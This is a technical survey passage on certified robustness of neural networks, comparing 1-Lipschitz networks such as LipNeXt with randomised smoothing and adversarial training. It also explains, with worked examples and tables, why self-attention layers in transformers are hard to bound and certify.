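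Adding depth helps less than adding width. At a fixed width of 2,048, networks with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 layers certified 22.4%, 24.7%, 26.2%, 26.9% and 26.8%. The gains had stopped by 128 layers, so certified accuracy keeps rising with parameter count only if the extra parameters go mainly into width. In another *LipNeXt* experiment, which compares networks of one billion parameters, the same 128-layer network certifies 28.9%. This 2.1-point difference between two results for the same architecture is larger than the typical gain from doubling the parameter count in the width experiment.

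On the full ImageNet dataset, going from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255, but doubled the training time per pass. If each further doubling in size added 1.3 points at radius 1, reaching 30% would take almost six more doublings, to over 100 billion parameters.

*LipNeXt* reports an improvement over earlier work of 8 points at radius 1 and 3 points at 36/255. The comparison at radius 1 is with LiResNet, a residual network from 2023 with 51 million parameters, about a fortieth of LipNeXt's two billion. At 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRO by 3.6 points if neither uses generated images. Its lead over BRO with generated images is only 0.5 points, even though BRO has just 86 million parameters.

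On CIFAR-10, increasing a network's size alone can reduce certified accuracy. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters without generated images raised it by 2.0 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 at 108/255. *LipNeXt* attributes such losses in still larger networks to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but not on new ones. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) had observed that the best Lipschitz networks of the time tended to underfit. At today's sizes, the shortage of data is now the bigger problem on small datasets.

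### Layer, loss, data or size?

Separate comparisons on CIFAR-10 show roughly how much the layer, the loss, the data and the size each contribute to certified accuracy, though no single experiment varies all four together. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| What changes | At 36/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer: LOT replaced by BRO, both with generated images | +1.9 | +2.3 |
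| Size: LipNeXt from 64M to 256M parameters, no generated images | +2.0 | −2.6 |
| Data: generated images added for BRO | +7.7 | +12.0 |
| Data: generated images added for LipNeXt, 256M | +6.0 | +11.6 |
| Loss: AOL with a target radius of 1 instead of 1/4 | −0.4 | +14.9 |

The first row gives the range from worst to best across seven methods that *LipNeXt* compares, using networks with 59 to 83 million parameters. Cayley layers, which came last on CIFAR-10 in the 24-hour comparison, certify 77.7% in this row, only 0.6 points behind BRO. The method listed as "Lip-reg" certifies 78.1%, although it apparently has no orthogonal layers and only penalises its Lipschitz bound in the loss. The networks differ in size and perhaps in training settings, so their ranking means little. But the small spread is good evidence that the choice of layer is not what limits their certified accuracy.

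More training data raises certified accuracy the most, especially at larger radii. Earlier results also show this. The *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* reports 64.4% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 for a LOT network with 27 million parameters, and 69.1% for one with 5 million parameters and generated training images. On ImageNet, which has far more real images, adding generated ones raised BRO's certified accuracy by 3.1 points.

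The loss mostly trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy at larger radii, as in the AOL experiment. LipNeXt shows the same trade-off on ImageNet. Training its two-billion-parameter network for radius 1 instead of 36/255 lowered clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%. The training radius for each network went up to 1.5 times the radius under test.

The smaller LipNeXt's 3.4-point lead over BRO at 108/255 could come from its loss or its architecture, since LipNeXt uses the EMMA loss, BRO uses logit annealing, and their architectures also differ. The choice of activation made little difference within LipNeXt. At 36/255, the network certified 72.7% with MaxMin and 73.2% with the best setting of its own activation, which takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

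### Comparison with randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also relies on a Lipschitz bound. Let p be the probability that the base classifier assigns an image to a given class after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. If Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, then Φ⁻¹(p) is a 1/σ-Lipschitz function of the image, whatever the base classifier is. Brau and colleagues derive the usual smoothing certificate from this:

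certified radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes. If only two classes ever win votes, this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 1/8, the value that Prach and Lampert used on CIFAR-10, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires p₁ to be at least 87%.

Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a deep network, so the certificate relies on a sample of noisy copies. Even if all n copies get the same label, p₁ could be a little below 1. The chance of n identical labels is p₁ⁿ, so with a permitted error of 0.1% we can rule out only values of p₁ for which p₁ⁿ is less than 0.001. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, we can conclude that p₁ is at least 0.9931, which certifies a radius of 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, the largest radius we can certify is still only 3.81σ.

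Larger radii therefore need stronger noise as well as more votes. To certify a radius of 1 with 100,000 votes, σ must be at least 0.26, or 67 grey levels per value. The base classifier then has to recognise images through heavy noise, which is why removing the noise first helps so much. Prach and colleagues wrote in 2024 that smoothing with such a denoising step could reach state-of-the-art robustness. *LipNeXt* tests ImageNet networks at radius 1 because smoothing papers commonly use that radius. However, it lists no smoothing scores beside its own 22.4%, so its tables show a lead only over other Lipschitz networks.

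Lipschitz networks have a clear computational advantage over smoothing. They certify a prediction in one forward pass, while smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes, and sometimes 100,000. At 100,000 passes per image, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take a billion passes. According to *LipNeXt*, most smoothing papers therefore test at most 1,000 images.

*LipNeXt* also argues that a false-certificate rate of up to 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. That rate is easy to reduce, which weakens the objection. For a unanimous vote, doubling the number of noisy copies cuts the permitted error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius. A Lipschitz certificate has no sampling error, but it can still be wrong if the norm estimates or arithmetic behind it are inaccurate.

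### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training, which attacks the network during training, is the standard method for making networks resist known attacks. Brau and colleagues report that the current best result on CIFAR-10 is 74% accuracy under attack, from a network trained on 300 million generated images.

This figure is not comparable with the higher 81.7% that LipNeXt certifies. Brau and colleagues do not state the size of the attack. The usual benchmark for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 grey levels. The ℓ2 length of such a change can reach 1.74, which is twelve times the radius of 36/255. Even at a radius of 1, the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the tables is about 31%.

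Measuring attacked and certified accuracy on the same network gives a fairer idea of how much lower accuracy is when robustness must be proved. For Trockman and Kolter's Cayley and RKO networks, the gap between the two at a radius of 36/255 was between 6 and 9 percentage points. Some of the gap comes from images whose predictions are stable but whose margins are too small to certify, and some may come from images that the network would misclassify under a better attack.

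On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks is now close to that of ordinary networks. The largest LipNeXt model, trained with generated images, reaches 92.7%, while an ordinary network that Prach and Lampert trained without them reached 94%. The gap is wider on harder datasets, and *LipNeXt* calls weak ImageNet performance the main criticism of Lipschitz-based certification.

Adversarial training also needs much more compute to reach higher accuracy. The 74% result took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The scaling law that Brau and colleagues cite predicts a plateau at about 90%, and approaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

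## Why are attention layers harder to certify?

Transformers use attention to combine information from different parts of the input. A linear layer combines its inputs with fixed weights, so the norm of its weight matrix limits how much it can stretch distances. Attention computes its weights from the input, so standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the inputs are bounded. Several methods can certify transformers, but transformers with a deterministic Lipschitz certificate have not yet matched 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks.

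### Weights that depend on the input

A transformer cuts its input into pieces, such as words or patches of an image, and represents each piece by a vector called a token. Self-attention replaces every token with a weighted average over all the tokens. For tokens x₁, …, xₙ it takes three steps:

1. Multiply each token by three trained matrices to get a query Qxᵢ, a key Kxᵢ and a value Vxᵢ.
2. Give each pair of tokens the score (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ)/√k, where k is the number of coordinates in a query.
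3. For each i, apply the softmax to the scores. This gives positive weights Pᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and the output is Σⱼ PᵢⱼVxⱼ.

If the weights Pᵢⱼ were fixed, the layer would be linear. With one number per token and V = 1, it would multiply the column of tokens by the matrix P. Scaling the rows of M to add up to 1 gives a P with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), whose norm is 1.144. Averaging can stretch distances slightly here because both outputs use the second token. If all n outputs copied the same token, the norm would be √n. These norms are finite and easy to calculate, but in real attention P depends on the tokens, which adds a term with no upper limit.

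Attention layers are harder to certify because they multiply tokens by each other, first in the scores and again when the weights multiply the values. The softmax alone does not cause the difficulty, since Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that its Lipschitz constant is ½ in every ℓp norm. If the keys and values stay fixed and only one query moves, the layer's constant is at most ½ times the norm of the key matrix times the norm of the value matrix (ignoring the factor √k). Doubling every token quadruples this bound.

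### Three tokens on a line

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm if none of its weight matrices is zero. To see why, suppose there are three one-dimensional tokens, 0, s and −s, and all the trained weights are 1. The first token's scores are all zero, so it gives each token an attention weight of ⅓, and its output is 0.

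Now move the first token slightly. The score of token j changes at the rate xⱼ, so the weight shifts towards s or −s. The output changes at a rate equal to the variance of the three tokens, 2s²/3, plus ⅓ because the first token is also one of the values. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is therefore

(2s² + 1)/3.

The derivative of the first token's output with respect to that token, evaluated at 0, is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. With s = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its output from 0 to 5.76.

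The general proof works in the same way. Kim and colleagues set one token to zero, which makes its attention weights equal, and spread the others out. Their variance has no upper limit, so neither does the slope. Adding trained biases to the queries and keys does not help. Attention therefore cannot be made 1-Lipschitz everywhere by dividing it by a constant, as a matrix can with spectral normalisation.

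### Bounded tokens

The proof needs tokens of unlimited size, whereas pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1. As Kim and colleagues point out, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any closed and bounded set, but it may be too large to be useful. Token size at a later layer also depends on the weights of the earlier ones, so each layer needs its own limit. Passing the tokens through a sigmoid would keep them in a fixed range, but gradients can vanish where the sigmoid is flat.

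Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) calculate an explicit bound in *How Smooth Is Attention?* If there are n tokens, each of length at most R, and A = KᵀQ/√k, then the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

With unit weights and three tokens, the bound is 6.9 for R = 1 and 624 for R = 10. The second value is about nine times the slope of 67 in the example, though the slope may be larger at other inputs. For large R, the bound quadruples if the tokens are twice as long or if there are 16 times as many. In the language model BERT, tokens entering one attention layer typically have length 15.5. For 100 tokens of that length and matrices of norm 1, the bound is about 8,300.

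A better proof could not remove the growth with √n, because Castin and colleagues show that if V is the identity, the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 unless n is exponentially large compared with R². They checked that this exception never applies to BERT or GPT-2 in practice. A 224 × 224 image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 196 tokens, so the constant of such a layer would be at least about 7. Making the layer 1-Lipschitz would mean dividing its output by at least that much.

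For very long inputs, a second bound is better because it does not depend on n:

‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · e^(2‖A‖R²).

With unit weights and R = 1, this bound is 29.6, which is smaller than the first bound for 59 or more tokens. With R = 10, it is about 10⁸⁹. Castin and colleagues prove that exponential growth of this kind does occur when n is large enough, for inputs in which all tokens but one are identical.

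Castin and colleagues measured the local slope of attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 on ordinary text, using passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news texts. In most of the models, the slope grew approximately with the fourth root of the number of tokens, compared with the square root on inputs designed to be difficult. In the trained GPT-2, it could grow even faster, apparently because longer texts had larger token vectors.

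They also prove that, for almost any input, scaling up all the tokens together eventually keeps the slope below about ‖V‖√n, whatever R is. Each token then gives nearly all its weight to one token, so the weights barely change. The exceptions are inputs with exact ties between scores, such as the tokens 0, s and −s. These ties have probability zero for random inputs, but a certificate must also cover an attacker who looks for them.

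### Layer normalisation moves the problem

Most transformers already limit the size of their tokens through layer normalisation. For each token x, it subtracts the mean μ of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε), followed by a trained scale and shift for each coordinate.

Here σ² is the variance of the token's coordinates and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Before the trained scale and shift, the output for a token with d coordinates has length at most √d, so the bounds for attention apply. But normalisation is very steep when a token's coordinates are nearly equal. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a common choice, the token (0.001, −0.001) becomes (0.30, −0.30) while (0, 0) is unchanged, so the distance between them becomes 302 times as large.

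Without the trained scale, the ℓ2 constant of layer normalisation is exactly 1/√ε, or 316 for this ε, and the layer reaches it at tokens with zero variance. Kim and colleagues derived a bound for changes measured by the largest coordinate, which also contains the factor 1/√ε and grows roughly in proportion to d. If ε is zero, the layer is not continuous. For two coordinates it returns (1, −1) or (−1, 1), depending on which is larger.

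A transformer has many normalisation layers, and the product bound multiplies their Lipschitz constants. A larger ε would lower the bound but make normalisation less effective for tokens with small variance. RMSNorm, which divides each token by its length without subtracting the mean, has the same problem for tokens near zero.

### Replacing dot products with distances

Kim and colleagues propose a form of attention with a finite constant on all inputs. Their L2 attention bases the weights on the distance between a query and a key. For H heads and tokens with D coordinates,

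Pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(−‖Qxᵢ − Kxⱼ‖²/√(D/H)).

The queries and keys must use the same matrix, Q = K, so that every token is at distance zero from itself and gives very little weight to tokens far away. In the example, the weight of the distant tokens falls like e^(−s²), which shrinks faster than s² grows. Without the shared matrix, two distant tokens could be equally close to the query and share most of its weight, and the slope would again be unlimited. The layer also multiplies the average by an extra matrix built from Q, which the proof of the bound requires.

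The table shows the same derivative at the tokens 0, s and −s for three kinds of attention with unit weights. The last row is for cosine attention, which scales the queries, keys and values to nearly unit length, using a smoothing constant of 0.01.

| Attention | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.00 | 67 | 6,667 |
| L2 distance | 1.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cosine | 9.93 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

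For L2 attention, this derivative is at most 1.65 for any s. The proven bound for the whole layer is much larger, and for n tokens it grows like √n · log n in the ℓ2 norm. With 196 tokens and unit weights, it is 189. If distances are measured by the largest single coordinate, the bound is 13.5 and grows only like log n. Kim and colleagues do not know whether the factor √n is necessary. They found growth closer to log n in numerical searches, which may have missed the worst inputs.

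They tested the layer on predicting the next character of English text from the Penn Treebank, using a fixed learning rate. In the contractive version, they divided each attention layer by its bound for the largest coordinate. The table gives the best test loss during training, where lower is better.

| Attention | 2 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.017 | failed | failed |
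| L2 distance, Q = K | 1.168 | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.027 |
| L2 distance, contractive | 1.246 | 1.079 | 1.060 | 1.029 |

With enough layers, L2 attention is almost as accurate as dot-product attention, and it can be trained at depths where dot-product attention fails at the same learning rate. The contractive version needs about twice as many layers to reach a similar loss. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues found that requiring Q = K slightly reduced performance by itself, and extra parameters did not make up the difference.

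These networks do not come with robustness certificates. The contractive layer sits on a residual branch, and adding its output to the input can still nearly double the distance between two inputs. Kim and colleagues wanted an invertible block, and a branch with a Lipschitz constant below 1 is enough for that.

### Cosine attention in LipsFormer

Qi and colleagues (2023) change several parts of an image transformer in *LipsFormer*. Their attention first divides each query and key by its length. The score is then the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by a scale τ:

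Pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(τ · cos(Qxᵢ, Kxⱼ)).

This stops the scores from growing with the tokens. The values also need a limit, because a small change in the attention weights has a large effect if the values are far apart.

Dividing by the length ‖q‖ is steep near zero, for the same reason as in layer normalisation. Replacing ‖q‖ with √(‖q‖² + ε) makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but the slope in the three-token example then approaches (2τ + 1)/(3√ε). With τ = 1, this limit is 10 for ε = 0.01 and 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶.

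LipsFormer replaces layer normalisation with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also multiplies each residual branch by a weight α. If each branch has Lipschitz constant 1, each block's constant is at most 1 + α. The product of these bounds over N blocks is below 2.72 when α = 1/N, compared with 2ᴺ when α = 1.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) describes two remaining gaps in LipsFormer. LipsFormer does not limit its weight matrices during training, so nothing keeps the Lipschitz bound small. Its official code also sets ε to zero when normalising queries and keys, which may leave the network with no Lipschitz bound.

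### Transformers trained under an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues keep a bound throughout training. They limit the norm of every weight matrix after each update, remove layer normalisation and replace each residual sum with a weighted average, in which the branch has weight 1/N in a network of N layers. Their attention uses scores divided by d instead of √d:

⅓ · softmax(QKᵀ/d)V,

where Q, K and V now stand for the matrices of queries, keys and values. An earlier proof by Large and colleagues shows that this layer is 1-Lipschitz if the root mean square of each query, key and value is at most 1. The factor ⅓ allows for the three ways in which a token enters the calculation.

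Limiting the scores to between −1 and 1 makes it hard for attention to concentrate on one token, because no token can get more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. Among 1,000 tokens, the largest possible weight is about 0.7%. Multiplying the scores by a larger number allows sharper attention but raises the Lipschitz bound.

Newhouse and colleagues trained networks with 145 million parameters to predict the next token in internet text. Accuracy is the percentage of tokens a network predicts correctly.

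| Network | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 39.4 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1 |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 |
| Weight norms up to 16, four times as much text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 |

With a bound of 10²⁶⁴, even a huge margin gives a certified radius of practically zero. Once the weight norms exceed 1, the tokens can grow from layer to layer, which raises the bound for each attention layer. The product rule then multiplies these bounds. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the bound is very loose, because the largest activation they saw in this network was 160, against 148,480 in the baseline. However, a network with small activations can still have a steep slope.

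The bound of 10 is low enough to be interesting, but it applies to the largest root-mean-square change in any token, not to the ℓ2 norm. If the output scores are measured the same way, a network with 768 numbers per token and 50,000 possible next tokens has an ℓ2 bound of about 81 for each prediction. The calculation, as described, also makes the reported bound too low by dividing twice by 1.1289, the steepest slope of the GELU activation. The first division is part of the network and already reduces the activation's Lipschitz constant to 1. For weights of norm 1, the error is at most about 12%.

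A small transformer, with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2, came closer to a useful guarantee. It predicted 60% of tokens correctly on Shakespeare text and had a lower loss than a public baseline (1.29 against 1.47), though Newhouse and colleagues note that the baseline may not be well tuned. They did not certify any transformer's predictions, and they tested resistance to image attacks on a fully connected network with 45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

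### Designs meant for certificates

Other researchers aim at certification directly. *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) makes all the linear maps inside attention orthogonal and then bounds the remaining effect of the softmax. This gives deterministic certificates on language tasks, and its abstract reports better results than earlier ways of certifying transformers. An ℓ2 certificate for text usually covers changes up to a certain size in the vectors that represent the words, so it covers replacing a word only if the new word's vector is close enough to the original.

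*CertViT* lowers the Lipschitz bound of a pretrained image transformer instead of training one from scratch. Its abstract says that earlier Lipschitz methods were limited to networks with fewer than 6 million parameters. However, some convex potential networks have 236 million.

The gradient step behind convex potential layers also extends to attention. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies attention layers of this kind, which are 1-Lipschitz on a bounded set if the step is short enough for that set. The idea is easiest to see with fixed keys k₁, …, kₙ. The function

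f(x) = log Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·x)

is convex, and its gradient is the average of the keys under attention weights. The step x − h∇f(x) is therefore 1-Lipschitz if h is at most 2 divided by the smoothness of f, which is the largest variance of the keys in any direction and under any weights that attention can produce. For the keys 0, 10 and −10, this variance is 66.7, so h can be at most 0.03. The layer never stretches distances, but widely spread keys force it to take very short steps. Real self-attention is harder to handle, because the keys move along with the tokens.

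Some networks described as transformers avoid the difficulty by leaving attention out. In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) replace it with a 1-Lipschitz shift of the image that has no trainable parameters. LipNeXt also uses shifts, and the paper's stated reason is that attention lacks straightforward Lipschitz control. Certified accuracy from either network shows that some other parts of a transformer can work under a Lipschitz constraint, but it is not evidence about attention.

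### Certifying only the neighbourhood of an input

Attention's lack of a global constant does not mean that nobody can certify a transformer. A certificate concerns the inputs within some distance r of one input x, and a local Lipschitz bound L needs to hold only there. The prediction is then stable within the smaller of

r and margin/(√2 · L).

Local bounds can be much lower than global ones. In the three-token example with s = 10, the derivative is 67 when the first token is 0, but only 0.009 when it is 1, because nearly all its attention weight then goes to the token at 10. If the other tokens stay fixed and the first moves between 0.5 and 1.5, the derivative is at most 0.75. In 2025, Yudin and colleagues proposed a local bound for transformers that accounts for how attention weights are distributed. The guarantee is deterministic, but it requires bounding the slope throughout the neighbourhood.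 Castin and colleagues measured slopes on real text only at sampled inputs, so their measurements cannot certify robustness.

Bound propagation can certify a prediction without a Lipschitz constant. It starts with a range for every input coordinate and calculates a range for each later quantity, ending with the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the prediction is proven stable. In the example with s = 10, let the first token range from −0.1 to 0.1. Its score with the token at 10 then lies between −1 and 1, so the weight of that token lies between 0.09 and 0.67. Combining such ranges gives an output range of −5.81 to 5.81, compared with a true range of −5.76 to 5.76.

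The ranges are rarely so accurate after several layers, because simple bound propagation treats two uses of the same quantity as unrelated. For example, if x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, it gives x − x a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Attention uses every token as a query, a key and a value, so these errors build up quickly. More careful methods track linear relations between the quantities, which takes more computation for every input. The guarantee is again deterministic, but a failed proof doesn't show whether the network is robust at that input. Researchers are still developing such methods for attention, and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) is among the newest work.

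Randomised smoothing applies to a transformer without any changes, because its probabilistic certificate doesn't depend on the slope of the base classifier.

### Results at equal radii

Convolutional and shift-based designs lead in certified robustness among networks with a deterministic Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues report in their 2026 tutorial that nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

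With smoothing, transformers do better on ImageNet than 1-Lipschitz networks. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise from images before passing them to a pretrained transformer, and certified 71% of their ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. LipNeXt's best certified accuracy on ImageNet is 41.2%, at a radius less than a third as large, though its guarantee is deterministic.
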